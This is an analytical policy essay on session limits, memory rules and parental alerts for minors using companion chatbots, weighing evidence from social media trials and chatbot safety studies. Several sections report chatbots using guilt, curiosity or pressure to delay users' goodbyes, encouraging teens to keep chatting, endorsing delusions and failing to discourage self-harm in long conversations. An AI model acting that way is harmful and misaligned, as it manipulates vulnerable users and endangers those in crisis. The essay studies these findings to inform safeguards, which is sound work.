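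The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. May and colleagues looked only at symptoms of depression, while Burnell and colleagues looked at subjective wellbeing, which includes life satisfaction. A student might feel less depressed after a break from Instagram without becoming more satisfied with her life.

The combined trials also tested different measures. In some, participants gave up social media completely, and in others they only cut down. Many trials lasted one to three weeks, and abstaining may make people feel worse before they feel better. If wellbeing fell by 0.10 standard deviations in five one-week trials of abstinence and rose by 0.25 in five longer trials of a daily cap, the average would be a rise of 0.075, which describes the effect of neither measure and might not be statistically significant.

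The Shores of Academia blog post *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* makes this criticism of Ferguson much more angrily. It argues that he treated withdrawal symptoms as evidence that social media is harmless, and combined mental disorders and general wellbeing in a single score. The British pilot gives the point about withdrawal some support, since many families described an irritable first week and a calmer time afterwards. But critics of social media should not use withdrawal to explain away every disappointing result. If withdrawal is the reason, longer trials should consistently find larger benefits.

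Expectations, on the other hand, probably inflate the measured benefit of quitting. There is no placebo for giving up Instagram, so participants know whether they have done it, and many will have read that Instagram is bad for them. Most trials also rely on questionnaires, so a participant who expects to feel better may report feeling better. This could account for a good part of an effect as small as 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations.

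Small samples add to the confusion. Maerevoet, Van de Casteele and colleagues (2025), in *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep*, tested a cap of 30 minutes a day and used phone data as well as questionnaires, which is better than relying on memory. But they had only 35 people in the capped group and 32 in the other. A simple comparison of groups that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, nearly three times May and colleagues' estimate. Trials this small will often miss a real effect and tend to exaggerate any they find. In another meta-analysis, *The Effect of Social Media Reduction on Depression and Anxiety*, the researchers took down their preliminary results because they were worried about the quality of the data.

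All the trials that Burnell and colleagues found studied college students or other adults, with an average age of 23. This is the biggest gap in the evidence for laws that protect minors. Adolescents might benefit more from limits, because they are still forming habits and need more sleep, or they might benefit less, because a parent has usually chosen the limit for them.

### When everyone has the same limit

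A trial usually asks one person to use social media less while her friends carry on, but a law would restrict all of them. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that small effects in such trials are therefore compatible with large effects from a rule for everyone. For example, a teenager who quits Snapchat on her own misses the group chat. If her whole class quits, the chat may end and her friends may suggest meeting instead, and her mood may also improve because theirs does.

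Felton also points out that quitting social media is different from never having used it. A 16-year-old who has compared herself with influencers for years may not lose the habit in three weeks, so the trials could show little benefit from a short break even if social media had done her a lot of harm.

Researchers can test the effect of a shared limit by assigning whole groups, such as school classes, to cut down together. Felton cites a 2026 trial of this kind by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani, which suggests that people benefit more when others around them also deactivate their accounts. But only about 33% of the other group members complied, so the trial is only weak evidence of what a universal rule would do. DSIT points to a forthcoming trial in Bradford that will restrict social media across entire school classes.

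Felton's argument is a reason not to conclude too quickly that a law would fail, but it doesn't show that one would succeed. South Korea and China restricted everyone below a certain age, and neither country's restrictions produced clear evidence of a benefit. The argument also applies less to companion chatbots, because they don't depend on a user's friends.

### Defaults, hard caps and chosen limits

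| Limit | Who could lift it | Change in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's 60-minute default | The teenager, at once | 1.5 minutes less on TikTok |
| South Korea's night ban | Nobody, legally | 3.6 minutes less online in 2012, no clear effect by 2014 |
| Limits in *Digital Addiction* | The user, from the next day | 22 minutes less on social media, video and browsing |
| Wellspent | The user | 29 minutes less on the most troublesome app |

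These figures aren't directly comparable. TikTok's and South Korea's are averages over broad groups, while the other two come from adults who volunteered for a study. Many of those volunteers probably already wanted to cut down, so offering the same tool to every teenager would almost certainly reduce use by less than 22 minutes.

Soft defaults, which users can dismiss in a second, have the weakest record because users soon learn to dismiss them without thinking. A 13-year-old in the British pilot had set a time limit on their phone before the trial, obeyed it for the first few days and then "just kept pressing ignore". Users also set their own limits in *Digital Addiction*, but a one-day delay before they could loosen them was enough to make the limits work. A default that only a parent can change is firmer still. Virginia chose this kind of default for its one-hour social media limit for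 under-16s, which the trade group NetChoice has challenged in court.

Hard caps are more difficult to judge, because it isn't clear that any government has managed to enforce one. A cap on one product or one kind of account is easy to get around. Adolescents in South Korea could play on a phone instead, and those in China could borrow an adult's account. We can't tell from these laws how a 14-year-old would be affected by a limit that actually made them stop after an hour. The British families came closest to testing this, but most of those with the 15-minute cap relaxed or abandoned it within a month.

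People who choose their own limits use their phones less, but this helps only those who want to cut back. The most attached users may be the least likely to sign up, or may set a limit so high that they never reach it. In July 2026 the British government nevertheless chose a voluntary social media curfew for 16- and 17-year-olds, from midnight to 6 a.m., according to ABC News' *UK unveils plans for social media curfew for older teens* (2026). Families in the government's pilot had tested a curfew that began at 9 p.m., with a passcode that only a parent knew.

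## How would a session limit work in a chatbot?

From July 2027, Adam's Law will by default limit minors in California to one hour at a time on a companion chatbot and two hours a day across all of one operator's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these limits. Operators will have to decide how to count the time and what to do when it runs out while a teenager is upset. Chatbots' safeguards have tended to weaken as a conversation gets longer, which is a reason for session limits that doesn't apply to games.

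### One evening in October 2027

Maya, a hypothetical 15-year-old in California, uses a general-purpose AI assistant on her phone. Her account isn't linked to a parent's, so nobody can change the default limits.

- **7:00 to 7:50 p.m.** She works through chemistry problems with the assistant.
- **7:50 to 8:00.** She puts the phone down and gets something to eat.
- **8:00 to 9:00.** She writes about a friend who has stopped speaking to her.
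- **9:30.** She comes back, more upset than before.

The law, in the text that GovBuddy reproduces, limits "a single continuous usage session" without defining what ends one. If the operator treats a 10-minute break as the end of a session, Maya can write about her friend for a full hour, but if only a 15-minute break counts, her hour runs out at 8:00, just as she starts. The law also sets no minimum gap between sessions, so an operator could end Maya's session after an hour and let her start another a minute later, which would make the cap little more than a break reminder.

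By 9:30 Maya has used 110 of her 120 minutes, so the assistant shuts her out at 9:40. Her time on chemistry almost certainly counts, because the daily limit covers all time spent "chatting with companion chatbots" and has no exception for schoolwork. If it didn't count, she could continue until 10:30. A teenager who spends two hours after school discussing a personal problem also can't ask the same assistant about chemistry later that day. An operator could avoid this by offering a separate study tool that can't meet a user's social needs, because the law wouldn't treat it as a companion chatbot.

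Time spent is also harder to measure in a chatbot than in a video app. Maya may ask a question, work on paper for six minutes and then type her answer. Careful homework looks like heavy use if the operator counts those six minutes, but a long evening can look short if it counts only the time she spends typing and reading. The law also doesn't define a day, so her two-hour allowance might reset at midnight.

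At 9:41 Maya can open another company's chatbot and get another two hours, because the daily limit covers only chatbots "under the operator's control". With three companies' apps, she could talk for six hours a day without exceeding any limit. The law's memory default makes switching easier, because her usual assistant can't use most of what she told it last week, so she loses less by starting over with a new one.

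### Adults under the same limits

If an operator applies the protections for minors to everyone instead of determining users' ages, a self-employed translator who uses a general-purpose assistant all day would lose access after two hours.

Few companies with many paying adult customers are likely to choose this option when they could ask for an age signal instead. It may suit a small app whose users rarely talk for an hour. It would also be the only part of the law to give at-risk adults a time limit, though they could remove it by proving their age.

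### Break reminders

Adam's Law replaces SB 243's three-hour break reminder with "usage reminders" and periodic notices that the chatbot is an AI, and sets no interval for either. Most minors would not reach a three-hour reminder under the new law, because the session limit would end the conversation after one hour.

Companies publish little about how long individual sessions last, but young people typically spend about an hour a day in total with chatbots, which suggests that few would see a three-hour reminder even without a cap.

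The table shows how much the interval matters if a user is equally likely to stop at any moment, however long the session has lasted.

| Average session | Sessions that reach one hour | Sessions that reach three hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2% | Under 0.001% |
| 30 minutes | 14% | 0.2% |
| 60 minutes | 37% | 5% |

Very long sessions are probably more common in practice than this assumption implies, because someone absorbed in a story or a crisis is less likely to stop. An hourly reminder would still appear in far more sessions than one every three hours.

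In August 2025, OpenAI added "gentle reminders" to long ChatGPT sessions. Teenagers now get one after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). This is a better design than a timer for continuous use, which might restart after a break. A teenager who chats for 50 minutes, eats dinner and chats for another 50 would still get OpenAI's reminder. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that the reminders also tell teenagers they don't have to answer ChatGPT straight away, which may ease the feeling that a message needs a reply.

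Teenagers and parents can also set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. Quiet Hours work like the curfew in the British social media pilot, which families found easier to follow than a 15-minute cap. Study Hours are much weaker, because the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that a teenager could leave the tutoring mode by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message. None of these features caps daily use, so OpenAI will have to add a cap for minors in California if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot.

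A reminder to take a break will probably achieve little if the chatbot's next message invites the user to stay. The institute's testers, who tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teenage version launched, found that ChatGPT still wrote like a friend when a teenager treated it like a person. Maxwell (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement*, adds that it still encouraged teenagers to keep chatting.

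### Chatbots that delay a goodbye

Some companion apps use guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep users talking when they try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps for this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion and then writing something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and counted those that used these tactics.

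PolyBuzz used manipulative goodbyes in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation designed for wellbeing, never used them, so companions that run on language models can work without manipulative goodbyes.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received a randomly assigned reply and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

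| The chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A claim that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

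Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of participants who kept writing, about three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

The most effective tactic kept people only 82 seconds longer than a plain goodbye, which adds up to under ten minutes a week for someone who says goodbye once a day. But each participant was a paid adult having a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. A lonely 14-year-old who has talked to the same character for months might find it much harder to leave, and nobody has tested that. The tactic would also reach the heaviest users most often. People said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of the conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, but in more than half of the longest ones on some platforms.

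Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from discouraging minors from taking breaks. This rule complements the time limits by helping a teenager who wants to leave a manipulative chatbot after 20 minutes, before a one-hour cap would end the session.

### Does it help to repeat that a chatbot is not human?

Most state chatbot laws require notices that the chatbot is an AI, but there is little direct evidence about the effects of repeating them. Repeated notices could help a user who has come to believe that the chatbot is conscious, but most users presumably already know that they are talking to software and would learn nothing new from them.

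The goodbye experiment suggests that knowing a chatbot is an AI doesn't stop people from treating it as a person. The researchers told participants they would be talking to an AI companion, but 43% of those who kept writing replied politely, and some reassured the chatbot after it wrote that it was afraid of being alone. If people behave this way within 15 minutes of being told this, a notice after one or three hours probably won't change much.

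The notice might hurt some lonely users. A teenager who has just written that nobody else listens to her may read "this is not a person" as confirmation that she is alone. This risk is plausible but not established, and it depends on the notice's timing and wording. A line at the start of a conversation, or one that suggests someone she could talk to, seems less likely to hurt than a banner that interrupts her while she is confiding in the chatbot. Twelve states now require periodic notices for minors, but no published trial appears to have compared these options among isolated teenagers.

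### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

Each time a language model writes a reply, it processes the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. If those messages have grown more affectionate or have accepted a user's strange belief, its next reply is likely to continue the pattern. The company's training and instructions work against this, but in a long conversation they have more text to counteract.

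OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raine family's lawsuit became public, acknowledged that safeguards can fail in long conversations. In its example, a chatbot at first correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline but, after many messages, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Cheng, Kang and Jiang (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, found a similar decline when they put three leading models through long mental health conversations. They argue that the decline comes from the models' attempts to comfort the user, so a filter for forbidden words would miss it.

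The most detailed evidence comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which used the chat records of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. The researchers gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had another model judge its reply. They repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation included. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

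GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with about 50% for the older GPT-4o. But its rate also rose as the conversation got longer, and it discouraged violence less often. Companies have since released newer models, which may do better or worse.

The test probably makes long conversations look somewhat more dangerous than they would be with a new model. Most of the old replies came from GPT-4o, and a newer model might never have written them. However, Moore and colleagues found that length still had an effect after they accounted for how often the earlier replies showed the same behaviour. The judge also disagreed with human raters fairly often, and 18 people can't represent all vulnerable users. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models over 30 simulated days of worsening delusions and found four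 patterns of response rather than one steady decline.

OpenAI reports more encouraging results. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a 50% improvement in safe responses to long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company gave no starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The tests also measure different things, and a chatbot can reliably refuse to describe a suicide method but still fail to discourage someone from suicide.

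If Maya and the assistant each write one message a minute, they will exchange 120 messages in an hour and reach 350 in almost three hours. A one-hour cap would therefore keep her well below 350 in one sitting. But the model's behaviour depends on the messages it processes, not on the time. If she returns to the same chat for an hour on three evenings, it will contain 360 messages by the end of the third.

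### What memory limits add

A session limit therefore protects safeguards only if the next session starts with a new conversation. Adam's Law mostly achieves this for younger teenagers by turning off memory of earlier conversations. But users aged 16 or 17 can reopen a stored chat, which puts the whole chat back into the model's input.

The law partly addresses the weakening of safeguards in 16- and 17-year-olds' chats. An operator can turn on full memory for them by default only if it has controls against "degradation" of its safety measures. For instance, the operator could stop the chatbot from returning to risky topics or limit the number of messages in a conversation. But reopening a stored chat doesn't count as memory under the law, so an operator could argue that these controls aren't required for one very long chat. A limit on messages or on the amount of text would address the problem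 more directly than a limit on minutes.

A chatbot that forgets earlier conversations can also miss signs of danger. Suppose Maya writes on Monday that she wants to die and on Wednesday asks how many painkillers are in a standard pack. Without Monday's message, Wednesday's question looks harmless. OpenAI addresses this with "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In the company's tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, its changes improved safe responses by 39% when signs of suicide or self-harm were spread over several conversations.

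Adam's Law in California allows safety summaries, but they might break New York's stricter memory rule. California's approach is better here because it limits the memory that makes a chatbot feel like a close friend while still allowing the memory that helps it recognise danger.

### When time runs out during a crisis

At 9:38, two minutes before her limit, Maya writes that she can't see the point of going on. Adam's Law doesn't explicitly exempt crises from its time limits, but it does require a crisis protocol that refers her to a helpline. If the operator determines that she is in imminent danger, it must also notify a linked parent or give her a direct way to reach 988, the American crisis line. The operator could satisfy both the time limit and the crisis requirements by closing the ordinary chat and leaving a crisis screen open. But if that screen cuts the conversation off mid-sentence,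 it could easily feel like a rejection.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, an operator with a million weekly users under a session limit would have about 1,500 such users each week. Most wouldn't be close to the limit during those conversations, though people in distress may well talk for longer than others.

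An operator can wind the conversation down gradually before the limit. At 9:30 the assistant would tell Maya that she has ten minutes left. It would then stop raising new subjects, help her decide what to do next, such as texting her sister, and end with a plain goodbye. Adults in the goodbye experiment usually left within seconds of a friendly farewell, which suggests that an ordinary ending works for people who are ready to go, though it may not work for someone who wants to stay.

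**An exemption for crisis support.** The operator could suspend the limit when the system detects signs of suicide or self-harm. This would avoid cutting off a user in crisis, but only if the system detects the signs. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT for Teens failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made. Teenagers could also learn that mentioning self-harm gets them more time. An exemption with no time limit would also prolong the conversations in which weaker safeguards matter most. A short extension, restricted to support and help contacting someone, would be safer than letting the original chat continue.

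A chatbot could hand the user over to a counsellor, who can ask questions, judge the danger and call for help. In August 2025 OpenAI was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT. China's draft rules would require a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly mentions suicide. But a teenager who chose a chatbot because she didn't want to talk to a person may close the app when a counsellor joins. The chatbot could make this less likely by asking her first and staying in the conversation until the counsellor answers.

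These designs work best together. The wind-down would be used on ordinary evenings, and the extension would give a distressed user time to reach a counsellor. The operator would still need to use the same protocol in the first ten minutes of a chat, because most crises will arise before the user reaches the limit.

### How far do findings from feeds and games apply?

The trials on social media and games are a fairly good guide to whether teenagers will obey a limit in a chatbot. TikTok's default limit barely reduced use, and a dismissible reminder in a chatbot would probably do no better. Adam's Law sets firmer limits that only a parent can lift, but a teenager can still switch to another app.

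The 15-minute cap in the British pilot was hard to follow because of the interruptions it caused. Interruptions may be even more frustrating in a chatbot, which offers only conversation. But an hour is long enough to finish most exchanges, and a chatbot, unlike a phone's timer, can bring a conversation to a close.

The trials are less useful for predicting the effect on harm, because they measured what happens when people spend less time on an app whose content stays much the same. Although a video feed may drift towards more extreme material, a chatbot's own replies can become less safe within one conversation. A session limit could prevent some harm even if total use didn't fall, provided each new session started fresh. A daily cap may do less to reduce loneliness, since heavier ChatGPT users gained no more than others from giving up AI.

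Character.AI does not seem to have published what happened when it briefly limited minors to two hours a day. Starting in July 2027, operators in California could learn more. They can't set a default limit longer than an hour, but they could randomly assign teenagers to an abrupt or gradual ending, and to a limit on minutes alone or on both minutes and messages. They would also need to ask the teenagers what they did next, because the operators' records would show that Maya left at 9:40 but not that she opened a rival chatbot a minute later.

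## Does supervision by parents or professionals protect users?

A parent might notice that Maya had switched to another company's chatbot, but few parents use the tools that companies offer them. Snapchat and Discord disclosed in 2024 that fewer than 1% of their underage users had an account linked to a parent's, and no chatbot company appears to have published its own figure. In tests of ChatGPT, a user on a linked account could talk explicitly about suicide for an hour without the parent receiving an alert. Professional supervision is even rarer, because the laws on AI therapy restrict what a chatbot can do without a clinician but don't provide one.

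### Consent, settings, alerts and reading

A parent can consent before a child starts using a chatbot, control the settings, receive alerts about danger, or read the conversations.

| Form of supervision | What companies offer | What Adam's Law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before use | Google needs a parent to set up an under-13's account; ChatGPT accepts 13-year-olds without a parent | No consent, but parents can block access for under-16s |
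| Control of settings | OpenAI, Meta and Google offer it | Parents can change every default |
| Alerts about danger | OpenAI sends them for self-harm, disordered eating and bans for violence | An alert to a linked parent or a direct route to a crisis line |
| Reading conversations | Meta shows topics; OpenAI shows nothing | No access, but parents keep any existing right to request a child's data |

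In 2025, Character.AI introduced weekly emails to parents that listed a teenager's time on the app and favourite characters but not the conversations. These emails matter less now that the company excludes minors from open-ended chat.

A parent or teenager can ask to link their ChatGPT accounts, and the other must accept. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent can then turn off features such as voice, image generation and memory, or set Quiet Hours. Most of these settings are permissive by default, with memory on and no hours blocked. The teenager can't change them but can unlink the accounts at any time, and the parent gets a notice. From July 2027, teenagers in California will have less reason to unlink, because Adam's Law will require unlinked accounts to keep its strict defaults.

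Meta says a supervising parent can see the topics a teenager has raised with Meta AI in the last seven days. The Assembly committee says parents can also limit which chatbots a teenager uses and for how long each day. A list of topics reveals less than a transcript, but a teenager who has asked about contraception or sexuality may still worry about a parent seeing it.

Adam's Law never requires an operator to alert a linked parent. Even when a minor is in imminent danger, the operator can offer a direct connection to a crisis line instead. An operator that does notify the parent must tell the minor, and the notice must not risk serious harm to the minor, according to the text on GovBuddy. The June draft was broader and would have required a notice within 12 hours whenever a linked account showed a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered, including severe psychological harm.

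An operator has a second duty once it knows that a minor has died or seriously self-harmed "based on" conversations with its chatbot. It must notify a parent if practicable, apparently even if the parent has no linked account, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This duty has no explicit exception for a dangerous parent, though an operator might argue that notifying one isn't practicable.

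The law doesn't give parents a way to read conversations in the app, but it preserves their ability to request a child's personal information under California's privacy law. If that information includes transcripts, a parent might obtain them through a formal request, even though OpenAI's support staff refuse to hand them over. It is unclear how far the right extends to a 16-year-old's conversations.

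### Few parents link their accounts

The best figures on parents' use of supervision tools come from technology companies' written answers to the US Senate, which NBC News reported in *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools*. Discord had about 2.7 million monthly users under 18 in the United States, and 15,500 minors' accounts linked to a parent's. Even if all the linked accounts were American, they made up only 0.6% of those users. Snapchat had 60 million daily users under 18, of whom 400,000, or 0.7%, were linked to a parent's account. Snapchat's figure is directly relevant to chatbots because parents use the same link to block its chatbot, My AI.

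Instagram has done better, but from a low base. Fewer than 10% of its teenage users had parental supervision at the end of 2022, according to a Washington Post report that Social Media Today describes. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) reports that the number of supervised American teenagers more than doubled in a year, but doesn't give the percentage supervised. A rise from 4% to 9%, for example, would fit that description and leave about nine in ten teenagers unsupervised. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate that the company's data showed that supervision tools in virtual reality went overwhelmingly unused. He was criticising his former employer, but Meta could settle the question by publishing the data.

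Parents seem more willing to set controls on a device than in individual apps. In a survey reported by Fortune (2025), 38% of parents used them on smart TVs and 35% on game consoles. A device needs to be set up once, whereas a family with three teenagers and five apps could have to link accounts 15 times. Meta now lets a parent supervise a teenager on Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its virtual reality service with a single invitation, but this doesn't help with chatbots from other companies.

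Defaults work much better than optional account links. Nine in ten teenagers have stayed in Instagram's default content setting, according to Meta figures in PPC Land (2026). Meta presents this as evidence that teenagers accept the setting, but teenagers need a parent's permission to loosen it, so the figure may mostly reflect families leaving settings alone. Families who do that keep the protective default but also leave their accounts unlinked.

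Adam's Law may increase the number of linked accounts by giving teenagers a reason to ask for a link. A 15-year-old would need a parent's help to use the chatbot for more than two hours a day or to have it remember her. But some parents would link only to switch off the limits and might ignore everything afterwards.

Operators will also have to promote parental controls through reminders and tutorials. By January 2028 they must test whether samples of parents and minors can find and use the safety features. No published trial seems to show how much promotion helps. The growth on Instagram came while Meta was both advertising its tools and changing teenagers' defaults, so the effect of the advertising alone is unclear. Texas's app store law links a minor's store account to a parent's before any download, which could make supervision nearly universal on new phones. But parents won't receive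 a chatbot's crisis alerts through that link unless the chatbot's operator builds a connection.

### Does monitoring work better than talking?

*Part A* of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, the Australian government's trial of age checks, concludes that parental controls and parental consent can both be effective, but for different purposes. Controls run continuously once a parent has set them up, so they may not adapt as a child matures, and they can intrude on an adolescent's privacy. Consent brings parent and child together when there is a decision to make. The trial evaluated whether these systems function but didn't measure whether they reduced harm to children.

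Research on parenting gives reason to doubt that parents learn most of what they know about their teenagers through surveillance. In *Parental Monitoring: A Reinterpretation* (2000), a study of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr found that parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children chose to tell them. Psychologists had previously treated that knowledge as a sign of close monitoring. Kerr, Stattin and William Burk then followed 938 adolescents and their parents for two years. What adolescents disclosed predicted what their parents later knew and whether delinquency changed, while parents' questions and rules predicted neither.

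These studies concern whereabouts and petty crime, not private conversations with a chatbot. Teenagers with less to hide may also disclose more, so persuading a secretive teenager to talk might not have the same effect.

Studies of monitoring software are weaker but suggest something similar. In *A Matter of Control or Safety?* (2018), Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 215 pairs of parents and teenagers and found that teenagers whose parents used control apps reported more online risks than the others. The apps may have damaged trust, but parents may also have installed them after something went wrong, which would produce the same result. Project MYST, an internal Meta survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents, found that supervision and controls had little association with teenagers' ability to moderate their use. Teenagers who had been through stressful events found moderation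 harder. The survey became public through testimony in a trial against Meta, according to The American Bazaar.

A content filter can still work when a teenager tells her parents nothing. But alerts and activity reports are useful largely because of the conversation that follows, which depends on the relationship the parent and teenager already had. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* includes questions parents can use in that conversation, such as whether the teenager would tell them if an AI wrote something uncomfortable.

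In the survey Fortune reports, 89% of children said they felt comfortable turning to their parents if something online made them feel unsafe. Yet most of the young people in RAND's estimate who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody about it. These findings are compatible, because telling a parent about a frightening stranger is much easier than telling them about wanting to die.

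### When alerts fire

OpenAI's software flags a possible danger. Trained reviewers then look at concerns about self-harm and disordered eating. If they find a serious one, the parent receives an email, text message or phone notification that describes the type of concern without quoting the conversation. In July 2026, OpenAI added alerts for accounts it bans over violence, and it added alerts for disordered eating soon afterwards.

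The most thorough outside test, reported in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), found that no parent received an alert when testers posing as teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for between five minutes and an hour. The testers used more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent.

The institute also left two linked accounts running for weeks while it worked through its standard questions.

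| Account | Prompts | Prompts that experts thought needed a crisis resource | Alerts | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT for Teens | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis message |
| After its launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

An alert system doesn't need to send a message for every prompt. One early alert about each danger might be enough, so sending only two for 251 serious prompts isn't necessarily a failure. The new accounts are stronger evidence of a problem, because the parents received no alerts at all.

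OpenAI disputes that conclusion. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the company says alerts can take a few hours to start after families link their accounts, because it first checks the parent's identity. Once alerts are active, it has committed to sending them in under an hour. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours, which may explain why they produced no alerts. Others had been linked for longer, and the institute stands by its findings.

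The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious one conversation is. The results fit that explanation, but four alerts are too few to establish it. OpenAI's reviewers could also have found the long-running accounts odd, since few real teenagers have a dozen mental health conditions one after another. The institute discloses that it receives money from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it tests.

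A faster system is possible. In the institute's tests of mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. But those apps have far fewer users, and a teenager who downloads one presumably expects more supervision than someone asking for help with algebra.

### False alarms and what parents do next

OpenAI has not published how many alerts it sends or how many are false. In *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta* (2025), the Finnish edition of its announcement of parental controls, the company accepted that there would be some false alarms and wrote that alerting a parent was better than staying silent.

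Human review is very important because crises are rare. Suppose a million minors have linked accounts and 1,500 of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the rate OpenAI estimated for its users as a whole. Software that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other minors would flag 1,200 correctly and about 4,990 wrongly, so about four in five alerts would be false.

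If reviewers then dismissed 90% of the false flags and kept 90% of the correct ones, parents would receive 1,080 correct alerts and about 500 false ones. At ten minutes a case, this would take about 26 full-time reviewers, which a large company can afford. But parents would get no alert for 420 of the 1,500 minors. If only 1% of the million had linked accounts, parents would hear about roughly 11 of the 1,500, and better detection can't make up for such low uptake.

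School monitoring software gives some idea of how common false alarms are in practice. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that officials in Lawrence, Kansas, had received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months from a program called Gaggle and judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Some of these concerned ordinary homework. Schools often use broad keyword lists, so a chatbot operator with the full conversation might raise fewer false alarms.

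No study appears to have examined what parents do after a chatbot alert. The nearest evidence is a 2016 evaluation by Carol Runyan and colleagues of a Colorado programme in which hospital staff advised parents of suicidal children to lock up medicines and guns. About three-quarters of the parents later said they had locked up all the medicines at home, compared with fewer than one in ten before. The study had no comparison group, and the parents had spoken to a trained person in an emergency department. Parents who receive only a text message might lock the medicine cabinet, or they might confiscate the phone instead. The alert should therefore include instructions on what to do first. OpenAI's alerts can include links to support, but those in the institute's test didn't include the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was an hour or a week old.

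### When the danger is at home

One of the institute's fictional teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lives with an abusive father and writes that he will kill her if ChatGPT contacts him. The testers received no alert from her accounts either. If her father were the linked parent, sending no alert might have been the right decision, and Adam's Law would allow it as long as the operator gave her direct access to a crisis line.

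Cases like hers are common enough to matter. In a 2021 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 11% of American high school students reported physical abuse by a parent or another adult at home during the pandemic. An operator can apply the exception only if it knows about the danger, and many abused teenagers will talk about wanting to die without mentioning the abuse.

Alerts can also put a teenager at risk by revealing a secret. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that school monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. That figure includes students who only knew someone who was outed, and school software can expose more than an OpenAI alert does. Still, even a self-harm alert without details may lead a hostile parent to demand the phone and read everything on it.

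A teenager may not be able to direct an alert to a safer adult, because ChatGPT lets each teenager link to only one parent or guardian. She can unlink her account. A worried parent may see this as a loophole, but it may let someone in Amara's position escape that parent's supervision. Unlinking still carries a risk because OpenAI notifies the parent.

The possibility of an alert could also deter teenagers whose parents are kind. In a study published in 2002, Diane Reddy and colleagues asked 950 girls at family planning clinics in Wisconsin how they would react if the clinics had to tell their parents about prescribed contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services or delay tests or treatment. The question was hypothetical, and people may act differently when they need care. But almost none said they would stop having sex, so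 the main effect of notification would have been that girls got less care while still having sex.

In a 1997 randomised trial, Carol Ford and colleagues had 562 Californian high school students listen to recordings of a doctor's visit. When the doctor didn't mention confidentiality, 53% were willing to return, compared with 62% when the doctor promised confidentiality with exceptions for danger and 72% when the promise had no exceptions. Honestly explaining a narrow emergency rule may therefore earn less trust than promising complete secrecy, but still be better than leaving teenagers to guess. Adam's Law requires operators to tell minors with linked accounts that the operator may notify a parent.

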